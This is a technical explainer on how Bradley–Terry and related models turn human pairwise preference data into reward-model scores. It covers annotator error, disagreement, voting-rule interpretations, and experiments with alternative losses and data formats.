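At a reward gap of 6, Bradley–Terry predicts one wrong choice in about 400. People make mistakes more often than that because they misread a question or click the wrong button. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, and some pairs contained the same response twice. In one round, they gave these pairs the top similarity score in 15 of 16 cases. The sample is small and comes from a different task, and one miss in 16 is compatible with an error rate anywhere from below 1% to 30%.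 In the memory study, people who repeated their judgements failed to confirm 12 of 46 preferences they had called strong, which also suggests that errors persist even when people call a preference strong.

Suppose annotators answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed in 2017, but a developer fits the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula to each pair.

| True gap | Better response wins, no random answers | Better response wins, 10% random answers | Fitted gap |
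|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55.0% | 54.5% | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 61.0% | 0.45 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 84.3% | 1.68 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 93.4% | 2.65 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 94.8% | 2.90 |

Small gaps shrink by about a tenth. Large gaps cannot exceed 2.94, so gaps of 4 and 6 become hard to tell apart.

Because all responses share one scale, errors on easy pairs also affect the harder ones. If three responses are spaced 3 points apart and annotators compare every pair equally often, the fitted spacing is only 1.95. The model then predicts that the higher-scored response wins 88% of comparisons between neighbours, when the actual figure is 91%, and 98% between the extremes, when it is 95%. A surprising answer changes the scores more than an expected one, so at a gap of 6 points it takes about 400 correct answers to balance one mistake.

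Wu trained reward models on real preference data after swapping some of the labels at random. Swapping 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses for a small model, and swapping 33% did so for a larger one. Accuracy, the share of pairs that the model ordered correctly, fell by less than one percentage point when 10% of the labels were swapped. A developer who checks only accuracy could therefore miss a large change in the scores.

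The harm from label errors also depends on which pairs are mislabelled. When Wu reversed 30% of the labels, choosing the pairs with the smallest gaps, the models learned almost nothing useful. Reversing the same number of easy pairs did much less damage. The test is extreme, because real annotators split on close pairs rather than getting nearly all of them wrong, but it suggests that a consistent bias on subtle preferences could do more harm than random mistakes on obvious ones.

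### What a fitted score means when the formula is wrong

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what training recovers when annotators do not follow Bradley–Terry. Let p be the actual share of judgements that favour one response in a pair, and q the share that the formula predicts. With unlimited data, training finds the scores that minimise the average of

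p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

over all the comparisons in the dataset. This quantity, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the prediction is exact. The fitted scores are therefore the closest Bradley–Terry approximation to people's choices, even if no true scores exist.

The average covers the pairs the developer chose to compare, so the scores depend on that choice too. In the two-in-three cycle, the scores are equal if annotators compare every pair equally often. If they compare A with B ten times as often as the other pairs, A scores 0.59 higher than B, with C halfway between them, although C still beats A two times out of three. Comparing B with C most often would give B the highest score. If the formula were right, the mix of pairs would affect only the precision of the scores.

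Pukdee and colleagues checked their result in a simulation. They altered a set of preference probabilities so that no scores could reproduce them, while leaving the closest Bradley–Terry approximation unchanged. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to about 131,000, the fitted scores approached that approximation as they did with the original data. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points with the original data, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 with the altered data, because more comparisons could not correct the formula's misfit.

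Pukdee and colleagues also say that the Bradley–Terry formula holds if, for a given prompt, the winning and losing responses are produced independently. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among winners to its frequency among losers. Editing a rejected response to create a better one breaks this independence, and they treat strong violations as a sign that Bradley–Terry may be the wrong model.

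The main defence of Bradley–Terry is that developers often need only a good ordering. When every item meets every other equally often, fitted scores give the same order as counted wins. A higher score then means that people chose the item more often against the same competition, however their errors are distributed. Fang and colleagues call ranking by counted wins robust for this reason. On Arena, for example, when Bakshi and colleagues corrected for near-copies and ties, predictions of new votes improved but the order of the models barely changed.

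This defence is weaker for reward models, since most responses appear in very few comparisons and rarely face equal competition. It is weakest for subtle preferences. Pukdee and colleagues point out that a fitted model keeps two responses in the right order if the error in the fitted gap is smaller than the true gap. An error of 0.3 can reverse a gap of 0.2 but not a gap of 2.

Training also uses the sizes of the gaps. Halving every gap has the same effect as doubling the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so a developer could undo it by halving the penalty. But random answers shrink large gaps proportionally more than small ones. In the example with 10% random answers, a gap of 6 starts out 12 times as large as a gap of 0.5 and ends up only 6.5 times as large. Training would then give small improvements in style more weight, relative to avoiding serious mistakes, than the annotators'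 preferences justify.

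## Checks on pooled judgements: disagreement and strength of preference

A reward model normally gives each response one score, regardless of who is judging. When annotators disagree, the Bradley–Terry loss combines their answers using only the share of people who chose each response. That share does not show why people disagreed or how strong their preferences were.

### What a 60–40 split can mean

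Suppose annotators choose response A over response B 60% of the time. The fitted score for A is then 0.41 higher than the score for B, since log(0.6/0.4) is 0.41. At least three situations would produce this result.

| Situation | Two people give different answers | One person gives different answers when asked twice |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone is unsure and picks A 60% of the time | 48% | 48% |
| 60% of people always pick A and 40% always pick B | 48% | 0% |
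| 20% always pick A, and the rest have no preference and pick at random | 48% | 40% |

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that no number of anonymous forced choices is enough to tell such situations apart. Asking the same people twice helps. Subtracting the last column from the one before it and doubling the result gives a measure of how much people's settled preferences differ, which is 0, 0.96 and 0.16 in the three rows. Allowing ties reveals how many people have no preference. The proof assumes that a person's two answers are independent, so people who remember their first answer will look more settled than they are.

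A developer would want to respond differently to noise than to a dispute between two groups who want different things, because more answers will average out the noise but will not settle the dispute.

Ranking two responses is the same judgement as comparing them, so it has the same problem. Longer rankings can help, because they link several answers from one person. Suppose that half the annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, as if everyone were guessing, but only two of the six possible orders appear. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that rankings of three or more responses are necessary to identify the mix of preferences among annotators. Developers lose this advantage of rankings when they split them into anonymous pairs. In this example, they could also find the two groups by having each annotator compare all three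 pairs and recording who gave which answer.

### How much people care

Now suppose that 60 people prefer A by 1 unit, 40 prefer B by 5 units, and everyone always picks their favourite. A still wins 60% of comparisons and scores 0.41 higher. But the average advantage of A is

(60 × 1 − 40 × 5) / 100 = −1.4

so B is better by 1.4 units on average. The fitted scores would be the same if the 40 people preferred B by only a hair.

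*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which harms the few students who need it.

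The average of −1.4 depends on the assumption that units are comparable between people, so that one person's preference of 5 counts as much as five people's preferences of 1. People's choices cannot confirm this assumption. If the 40 people express themselves more forcefully but prefer B by only 1 unit, A is better by 0.2 on average.

Ranking the two responses would not show strength of preference either, because 60 people would still put A first and 40 would still put B first. In a longer ranking, the number of responses someone places between A and B may hint at how strongly they prefer one to the other, but that number also depends on which other responses are on the list.

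Errors can carry some information about strength of preference, since people who care little make more of them. If each person follows the Bradley–Terry formula with the units above, the 60 pick A only 73% of the time, while the 40 pick B 99% of the time. B then wins 56% of comparisons and gets the higher score. But the option that is better on average doesn't always score higher. If the 60 prefer A by 2 units, B is still better by 0.8 units on average, but A wins 53% of comparisons.

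Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, proved that when each person makes only one comparison, no method can always find the response with the highest average benefit, however many people take part. If individual reward gaps can be as large as 5, their bound implies that no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best achievable average in the worst case, though typical populations may lose much less. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) also concludes that developers cannot learn the ranking by average reward without information about the annotators.

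Asking each person the same question several times would supply some of this information. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) showed that the number of times each person must compare the same pair grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest difference in average benefit the developer wants to detect. They make people comparable by assuming that everyone's errors follow the same formula with the same amount of noise. Real data rarely have enough repeats. Aiyer and Shao note that Chatbot Arena's January 2024 dataset had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, and those votes were not repeats of one question.

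### Asking about strength directly

Ratings could show that the 40 people care more. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting scores to numerical judgements by least squares recovers the average benefit, which would put B ahead. But this works only if everyone uses the scale in the same way, with equal steps between the numbers. A scale from 1 to 5 also cannot record a difference of 5 units. Graded comparisons, such as "slightly better" and "much better", let people judge the two responses side by side, but people may still use the same label for preferences of different strengths.

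Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, instead asked annotators how much they would hypothetically pay to replace one response with the other. They argue that the share of people choosing a response is a poor guide to how much the difference matters, because a response that corrects an obvious spelling mistake and one that removes dangerous medical advice may both win nearly every comparison. Five annotators gave more than 25,000 of these judgements and reported that each took roughly 6–10% longer than a plain choice. In one pair, the annotator valued a proper answer over an error message at 6.34, while in another, the difference between two accurate answers was valued at only 0.13.

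A model trained on these amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on plain choices. The amounts therefore contain some signal, though the test favours a model trained on the quantity it has to predict.

Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's amounts by that annotator's standard deviation, which keeps annotators with large amounts from dominating. But this assumes everyone cares equally on average. If gaps of 1 and 5 were typical of the two groups in the example, the division would make the gaps equal and put A ahead again. Whitfill and Slocum treat the developer's preferences as the target, so they do not try to settle how to weigh one person against another.

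### Bradley–Terry as a voting rule

The Borda count is a voting rule in which each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every candidate ranked below it. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley–Terry scores put responses in the same order as their Borda counts if the data are unlimited, the developer picks pairs at random, and each response can take any score.

A Borda count is a count of wins, so this is the familiar agreement between fitted scores and win counts. They agree because the best-fitting scores make each response's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the underlying equation to Zermelo's work on tournaments.

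*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank them red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. With two points for each first place and one for each second, red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, although three of the five people prefer blue to red. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to all the pairs scores red about 0.3 higher than blue and so predicts that red beats blue 58% of the time, when the true figure is 40%.

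Without green, blue would beat red. Green changes the result because the two people who prefer red to blue rank green between them, and the Borda count treats this as a stronger preference. The gap may reflect a stronger preference, but it may also reflect which colours happened to be available. The three people who prefer blue could also make it win by falsely ranking red last. The 2026 survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, crediting Dai and Fleisig, adds that elections have separate candidates, while the AI responses judged in RLHF vary almost continuously.

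According to Halpern and colleagues, the Borda count favours responses that nearly everyone finds acceptable over those that people love or hate. Critics object that this rewards blandness. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, except for some unusual distributions, the Borda count ranks responses by average benefit if people's opinions vary around each response's average in the same way. The Pell Grant example does not meet this condition, because opinions vary far more about information on the grant than about other content. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving more weight to people with extreme preferences could be dangerous.

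Pooled data can mix judgements made under different instructions as well as judgements made by different people. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons and tested them on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on the helpfulness data gave the harmful answer the higher score 52% of the time, compared with 4% for the model trained on the harmlessness data and 25% for the model trained on both. Developers can separate these judgements if they record which instruction each annotator followed, but people's unstated criteria are harder to record.

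Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training. Halpern and colleagues point out that this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat by a majority. Under this rule, Blue comes first. However, a majority vote makes a 60–40 split look unanimous, so the size of the gap no longer reflects how divided people were.

### Two conditions for a fair score

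*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) judges reward models by conditions from voting theory. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers A to B, A gets the higher score. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if one ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model can produce that ranking, the scores must follow it. The paper proves that Bradley–Terry can fail both conditions when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, even if every annotator ranks all the responses.

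In the colour example, the order blue, red, green agrees with every majority, so Bradley–Terry fails the majority condition even with no restriction on the scores. Whether this is a fault depends on what the developer wants. When 60 people prefer A by 1 unit and 40 prefer B by 5, the majority condition requires choosing A but B has the higher average benefit, so no formula can both meet the condition and maximise average benefit.

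Pareto optimality is harder to reject. The Borda count always satisfies it, so the failure comes from restricting the scores. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure with a single annotator. In a numerical version of this example, the annotator values clarity twice as much as practical advice, and the features are measured relative to response Z.

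| Response | Advice | Clarity | Value to the annotator | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Y | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reward model has a weight for each feature, and the squares of the two weights must add up to 1. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest with weights of about 1.00 for advice and 0.06 for clarity. These weights separate X clearly from the other two but put Y below Z, although the only annotator prefers Y. The difference between Y and Z is so small that ranking them in the wrong order barely raises the loss, and fitting the larger differences between X and the other two lowers it by more.

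The proof by Ge and colleagues needs no explicit limit on the weights, because disagreement between annotators has a similar effect. A large gap in either direction increases the loss when some people choose the other response. The pair that ends up in the wrong order is again two near-copies.

Hollender and Kraiczy proved that Pareto optimality can still fail when the reward model is more flexible, either a polynomial of any fixed degree or a neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width and suitable limits on its weights. Better data may help, since they also proved, under further assumptions, that weighted-sum rewards satisfy Pareto optimality if the differences between compared responses are equally large and point evenly in all directions. The majority condition can still fail with such data.

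These proofs show that failures can happen but do not establish how often they happen in large reward models. Hollender and Kraiczy note that many annotators will rarely agree unanimously, so they consider Pareto optimality more relevant when the voters are a few written principles, such as honesty and harmlessness. Ge and colleagues designed a variant of the Copeland rule that satisfies both conditions, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents another method that does. Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical and did not aim to outperform existing RLHF methods.

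### How much annotators disagree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets that kept each annotator's answer. In MultiPref, annotators compared responses directly. In HelpSteer2, they rated each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted the ratings into preferences. The researchers counted a pair of responses as diverging if annotators preferred different ones, unless every annotator had only a slight preference or none. They then examined samples of these pairs by hand to find the causes of disagreement, and one pair could have several causes.

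| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | About 10,000 | About 12,000 |
| Annotators per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Diverging pairs | 39% | 24% |
| Pairs with strong preferences on both sides | 11% | 15% |
| Cause: length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Cause: formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Cause: unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Cause: errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The last four rows are shares of the diverging pairs that Zhang and colleagues examined. The errors are mistakes in the responses, which some annotators may have missed or taken less seriously, so even these rows do not measure careless annotation. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual tastes rather than annotator error.

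The evidence for stable tastes is weaker than this suggests. Four annotators with identical scores who follow the Bradley–Terry formula would split on 40% of pairs with a reward gap of 2, which is about the rate in MultiPref. Ties make the comparison rough, but a high rate of disagreement doesn't by itself show that people want different things. The causes of disagreement show how the responses differed, but the same person might prefer the shorter answer today and the longer one tomorrow. Strong preferences on both sides are better evidence of real division, though only asking the same people again could confirm it.

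In Kreutzer and colleagues' translation experiment, the agreement scores for pairs were 0.24 between people and 0.51 between one person's two answers to the same pair. If we treat the answers as simple choices between two equally popular sides, we can estimate that roughly a quarter of the variation came from preferences that people shared, another quarter from stable differences between them, and half from inconsistency. The experiment was small, and some annotators may have remembered their earlier answers, which would inflate the estimate of stable differences.

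Inconsistent annotators can also shift the overall result. Ghafouri and colleagues found that in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent half of annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts, though some of those reversals could come from removing people who are sincerely more tolerant rather than from removing noise. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so inconsistent annotators are hard to screen out in advance.

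Many preference datasets lack the records needed to study how annotators differ. *MixDPO* (2026) reports that about 115 people produced Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and that the data do not identify who made each comparison. PRISM, a newer dataset, has more than 1,500 annotators and includes information about their backgrounds and values.

### How many annotators to ask

The right number of annotators per item depends on what the developer wants to know. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*, researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology simulated evaluations based on ratings of toxicity, safety and offensiveness. They generally needed more than ten people per item to capture the spread of opinion, whereas evaluations usually use three to five at most. To predict only the majority's verdict,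 it was better to have a few people rate each of many items.

Other simulations support collecting more answers per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, on a fixed budget, collecting as many as 100 answers per item could make comparisons between AI models more reproducible. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), the best number of answers per item rose from 40 to 100 for one safety dataset and from 9 to 20 for a toxicity dataset when the simulation accounted for each person's habits across items.

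*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reached the opposite conclusion. To get a stable ranking of whole systems, having one person rate each document worked better than having two people rate half as many documents. A ranking of systems averages over documents, so disagreement about any one of them matters less. Training a reward model also pools evidence across prompts, which is a reason to collect one answer on each of many pairs. But with only one answer per pair, the developer can't see which pairs people disagree on.

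It takes about 90 people to show that a 60–40 split on a single pair differs from an even split, using a 95% confidence interval. Far fewer people can show whether the split comes from individual uncertainty or from two groups with firm, opposing preferences, if each person judges the pair twice. If everyone is unsure, five people have only a 4% chance of all repeating their first answers. In practice, some people will be sure and others unsure, and estimating the proportion of each takes many more.

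## Training experiments with other data and other formulas

Annotators violate the assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model in several ways, but this matters to a developer only if some other method produces a better system. Researchers have tested whether other methods do by changing the data or the loss and evaluating the resulting reward model or AI system.

Several of these experiments use RewardBench, a public benchmark of 2,985 tasks. Each task pairs a better response with a worse one, and a reward model passes if it gives the better one the higher score. The overall result is the average accuracy over four categories. One category, Chat-Hard, pairs a good response with a great one, so it comes closest to testing subtle preferences.

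### Ratings and comparisons of the same responses

Before HelpSteer2-Preference, nobody could fairly compare ratings with pairwise preferences, because public datasets contained them for different responses. Wang and colleagues collected both for the same responses. Annotators rated each of two responses from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, then chose the better one and marked it as slightly better, better or much better.

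The researchers trained one kind of reward model to predict the helpfulness ratings by minimising the squared error. They trained another kind on 6,766 comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry loss and two variants of it that take into account the strength of each preference. All the models started from the same 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

| Training data and loss | RewardBench | Chat-Hard |
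|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings, squared error | 93.0 | 84.2 |
| Comparisons, ordinary Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 80.3 |
| Comparisons, Bradley–Terry with a margin | 91.5 | 78.5 |
| Comparisons, scaled Bradley–Terry | 92.7 | 83.5 |
| Ratings first, then comparisons with scaled Bradley–Terry | 93.7 | 85.7 |

The best model trained only on comparisons scored 0.3 points below the one trained on ratings. With this many tasks, a score near 92% has a standard error of about half a point, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as the loss uses everything the annotators recorded. Combining the two kinds of data gave the best result, which suggests that each contains something the other lacks. However, these annotators rated each response with both in view, and ratings of responses seen one at a time might be worse.

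Converting the ratings into pairs worked poorly in the researchers' early experiments. They hypothesize that people who rate responses don't try to separate them. Two responses can both deserve a 3 for helpfulness although one is preferable, and conversion turns them into a tie. The data fit this explanation, and the preferences lost in conversion are mainly slight ones. When annotators strongly preferred one response, the helpfulness ratings differed by three or four points in 93% of cases, so conversion would have kept the preference. When the preference was slight, the most common difference was one point, and annotators often had a consistent preference between responses with equal ratings.

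Chat-Hard results also depend on whether humans or GPT-4 decided which response was better. Another reward model scored 91.4 in this category, compared with 85.7 for the best one from Wang and colleagues. The two models were within about two points of each other on the parts judged by humans, but the other model led by 11 to 19 points on the parts judged by GPT-4. Wang and colleagues suspect that the other model had learned GPT-4's preferences from its training data.

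### Putting the strength of a preference into the loss

The margin loss, which Meta introduced for Llama 2, requires a larger gap when the annotator states a stronger preference. With m equal to 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", the two variants are

margin loss = −log(1 / (1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected − m))))

scaled loss = −m × log(1 / (1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected))))

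The scaled loss gives a "much better" judgement three times the weight of an ordinary one. If the chosen response already leads by 2 points, the ordinary loss pushes the scores apart with a strength of 0.12. When the annotator called the response much better, the scaled loss pushes with a strength of 0.36 and the margin loss with 0.73, because the lead is still one point short of the margin.

The variants also resolve disagreements differently. If 60 people find A slightly better and 40 find B much better, the ordinary loss puts A ahead by 0.41 and the margin loss by 0.40. The scaled loss weights the votes 60 to 120 and puts B ahead by 0.69. The margin loss also lets a minority with strong preferences win, but only when the vote is closer, such as 55 to 45, where it puts B ahead by 0.21. Both variants rely on people using the labels in the same way. Wang and colleagues avoided training on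 conflicting answers by averaging the annotators' answers for each pair beforehand.

On RewardBench, scaling the loss raised the score by 1.2 points over the ordinary loss, while adding a margin did not raise it. The advantage of scaling nearly disappeared when Wang and colleagues trained the same Llama model separately with DPO versions of all three losses. On Arena Hard, an automatic test of difficult requests, the three resulting AI systems scored between 52.6 and 52.9, with a margin of error of about 3 points. The Llama model had scored 55.7 before this training.

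### Fitting rankings whole

A developer with full rankings can use the Plackett–Luce model as the loss. For the ranking B, C, A, D it is

loss = −log P(B is best of all four) − log P(C is best of C, A and D) − log P(A beats D)

This loss uses the same four scores as the Bradley–Terry loss over all six pairs, so it takes almost no extra computation. But the two losses change the scores differently. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes each response's score up or down when the reward model still scores all four equally.

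| Response | All six pairs, Bradley–Terry | Whole ranking, Plackett–Luce |
|---|---|---|
| B | +1.50 | +0.75 |
| C | +0.50 | +0.42 |
| A | −0.50 | −0.08 |
| D | −1.50 | −1.08 |

At the start of training on pairs, swapping the top two responses in a ranking changes the score updates as much as swapping the bottom two. With Plackett–Luce, which uses the whole ranking, swapping the bottom two changes them three times as much as swapping the top two. Plackett–Luce is therefore most sensitive at first to the end of the ranking, where several survey researchers suspected people of being careless. If they are, splitting the ranking into pairs is safer.

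The evidence that fitting whole rankings works better than splitting them into pairs comes from experiments that didn't involve language models. Zhu and colleagues found this with simulated rankings, and Azari Soufiani and colleagues found it with people's rankings of sushi. A direct test would train two reward models on the same human rankings of AI responses, one with a loss for whole rankings and the other with a loss for pairs. InstructGPT's developers had suitable data but reported results only for pairs.

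AI judges can produce long rankings cheaply, but developers seldom keep the full rankings. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, in which an AI judge scores or ranks several responses to a prompt and the developer keeps one chosen and one rejected response. Annotator fatigue cannot explain the preference for pairs in this case.

### Ties and unanimous preferences

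Two old extensions of Bradley–Terry give ties a probability of their own. In the Rao–Kupper model of 1967, a judge who perceives a difference smaller than some threshold calls a tie. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) writes it as two shifted logistic curves. With σ for the logistic function, Δ for the reward gap and t for the threshold,

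P(A wins) = σ(Δ − t) and P(A wins or ties) = σ(Δ + t)

The Davidson model of 1970 starts from Luce's axiom instead. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) explains that Davidson wanted the odds of a win against a loss to equal the ratio of the two strengths, which the Rao–Kupper model does not guarantee. If A and B have strengths a and b, the probabilities of A winning, B winning and a tie are in the ratio a : b : ν√(ab), where ν sets how common ties are.

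Suppose that annotators call a tie 30% of the time when two responses are equally good.

| Reward gap | Ties, Rao–Kupper | Ties, Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 29% |
| 2 | 13% | 22% |
| 4 | 2% | 10% |

The Davidson and Rao–Kupper models differ little on subtle preferences and more on clear ones, but they can still give different score gaps for a close pair. If 40 people prefer B, 30 prefer C and 30 call it a tie, fitting Davidson to this pair alone gives a gap of 0.29, the same as dropping the ties. Rao–Kupper gives 0.22, close to the 0.20 from counting ties as half-wins. In a larger dataset, where all pairs share one tie parameter, each tie pulls the pair's scores together under either model.

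It is unclear how much these models help in practice. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports benefits from a Bradley–Terry model with ties, but its experiments used artificial ties instead of ties from human annotators. Artificial ties are a weak substitute because people choose a tie when responses are equally good, equally bad or too tiresome to compare.

Unanimous preferences are a problem because they make the gap between two Bradley–Terry scores grow without limit. Azar and colleagues responded with an objective usually called IPO. As *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* presents it, the system maximises the probability that its response beats one from a fixed comparison system, minus the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. A unanimous preference has a limited effect because a probability cannot exceed 1.

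Suppose B and D are the only possible responses and the comparison system picks each half the time. If a share p of annotators prefers B to D, B's average chance of winning exceeds D's by p − 0.5. Training raises the logarithm of B's odds against D by (p − 0.5)/β, where β is the strength of the penalty. Since p is at most 1, this increase is at most 0.5/β.

| Annotators who prefer B | Rise in B's log-odds, Bradley–Terry | Rise in B's log-odds, IPO |
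|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41/β | 0.1/β |
| 90% | 2.2/β | 0.4/β |
| 100% | Unlimited | 0.5/β |

Developers tune β separately for each method, so the useful comparison is within each column. Raising agreement from 60% to 90% multiplies the effect by 5.4 under Bradley–Terry and by 4 under IPO, so IPO gives subtle preferences somewhat more weight relative to clear ones. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether 90% agreement reflects a more important difference than 60% agreement does, which the votes don't measure.

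### Models without a single score

Models that allow ties still cannot represent cyclic preferences. Fang and colleagues point out that Thurstone's model and both tie models have the same restriction as Bradley–Terry, because they all depend only on the difference between two scores.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* removes the restriction by giving each response a list of numbers. In the simplest version, A has the numbers u_A and v_A, B has u_B and v_B, and the log-odds that A beats B are

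u_A × v_B − v_A × u_B

If v is 1 for every response, this expression is u_A − u_B, the ordinary Bradley–Terry gap. If u and v can both vary freely, we can picture each response as an arrow on a flat surface. Three arrows of length 0.89, pointing 120 degrees apart, exactly reproduce the cycle in which each response beats the next one two-thirds of the time.

The researchers trained this general preference model and a Bradley–Terry model on data built to contain cycles. On other pairs from the same data, Bradley–Terry correctly predicted 50% to 63% of preferences, and the general model predicted all of them. Single scores can match at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so this result was almost guaranteed. RewardBench is a more informative test because it wasn't designed around cycles. For that test, the researchers trained new models of both kinds on about 80,000 comparisons from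 various tasks. With a 2-billion-parameter base model, the general model scored 82.3 overall, compared with 74.9 for Bradley–Terry. With an 8-billion-parameter base model, the gap was much smaller, at 91.9 compared with 90.6. These are the best results from four list lengths, so they are slightly too favorable.

The researchers then used both kinds of model to train a chatbot, and measured how often an AI judge preferred its answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo. Such judges tend to favour long answers, so the test also provides a win rate corrected for length. The table shows the results after three rounds of training. SPPO is an existing training method, and GPO is a method the researchers designed for the general model.

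| Reward model size and method | Win rate, Bradley–Terry | Win rate, general | Corrected, Bradley–Terry | Corrected, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, SPPO | 42.1% | 45.6% | 40.0% | 36.1% |
| 2 billion, GPO | 44.2% | 48.3% | 42.2% | 37.7% |
| 8 billion, SPPO | 40.9% | 41.6% | 42.6% | 39.5% |
| 8 billion, GPO | 38.6% | 41.5% | 40.4% | 39.0% |

The general model had a higher raw win rate but a lower corrected one in every comparison. Its chatbots wrote longer answers, by 65% in the last row, which probably explains the higher raw win rates. The better RewardBench scores therefore did not clearly lead to a better chatbot.

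A model can also read both responses together and predict which one people prefer. This kind of model can express any pattern of preferences, but its answer may change when the responses swap places, and judging ten responses takes 45 comparisons instead of ten scores. Wang and colleagues trained such models on their own data, and the best scored 90.0 on RewardBench, 1.5 points below ordinary Bradley–Terry. They suspect that the task is harder to learn because the model has to evaluate and compare two responses at once.

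### When only the order matters

Sun and colleagues question the formula on different grounds, contrasting two uses of it that look alike. On the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, 130 AI systems had been compared more than 1.7 million times, with over 26,000 comparisons per system. This resembles a sports league, and the developer needs only one score per competitor. In reward modelling, each response typically appears in one comparison, so there are half as many comparisons as responses. Estimating separate scores for N competitors takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons, far more than reward data provide. The reward model must also score responses that nobody has compared.

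Reward models avoid this problem because they compute scores from the text. Two responses with similar features get similar scores, so a comparison of one is also evidence about the other. Sun and colleagues proved that, under smoothness assumptions, a neural network trained this way approaches the true reward differences as the data grow. Their error bound is tighter for pairs that are fairly close in reward.

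They then argue that a developer doesn't need the true differences. If the system generates many responses and returns the one with the highest score, any reward model that puts the responses in the right order selects the same one, even if the Bradley–Terry probabilities are all wrong. For example, scores of 0, 1 and 2 work as well as scores of 0, 1 and 6.

The argument works for picking the best of several responses, but reinforcement learning with a penalty also depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores. Suppose that three responses start out equally likely and β is 1. Training makes the best response 99% likely if the scores are 0, 1 and 6, but only 67% likely if they are 0, 1 and 2.

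If only the order matters, a simpler method may do. Sun and colleagues split each comparison into two separate examples, a response that won and a response that lost. They train an ordinary classifier to tell winners from losers and use its log-odds as the reward:

loss = −log σ(s_chosen) − log σ(−s_rejected)

Each response now has its own term, so developers can use almost any off-the-shelf classifier. The drawback is that a response that wins three times out of four gets a score of log 3, or about 1.1, whether its opponents were good or bad.

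The researchers compared the two losses in more than 12,000 training runs on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, using three language models and fine-tuned versions of each. An existing reward model supplied the preference labels, with random errors that were more common on close pairs. They judged each trained reward model by the quality of the response it picked out of 500. The classifiers generally did better, especially with noisy labels, but Bradley–Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. Human annotators disagree far more often than that, which seems to favour the classifiers.

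However, the simulated errors followed a logistic curve in the reward gap, as Bradley–Terry assumes. The formula was therefore correct for this data, and the classifiers' advantage must come from how the models learn from limited and noisy data. That advantage might not carry over to large language models trained in full, because these experiments used small reward models that took numerical summaries of the text as input.

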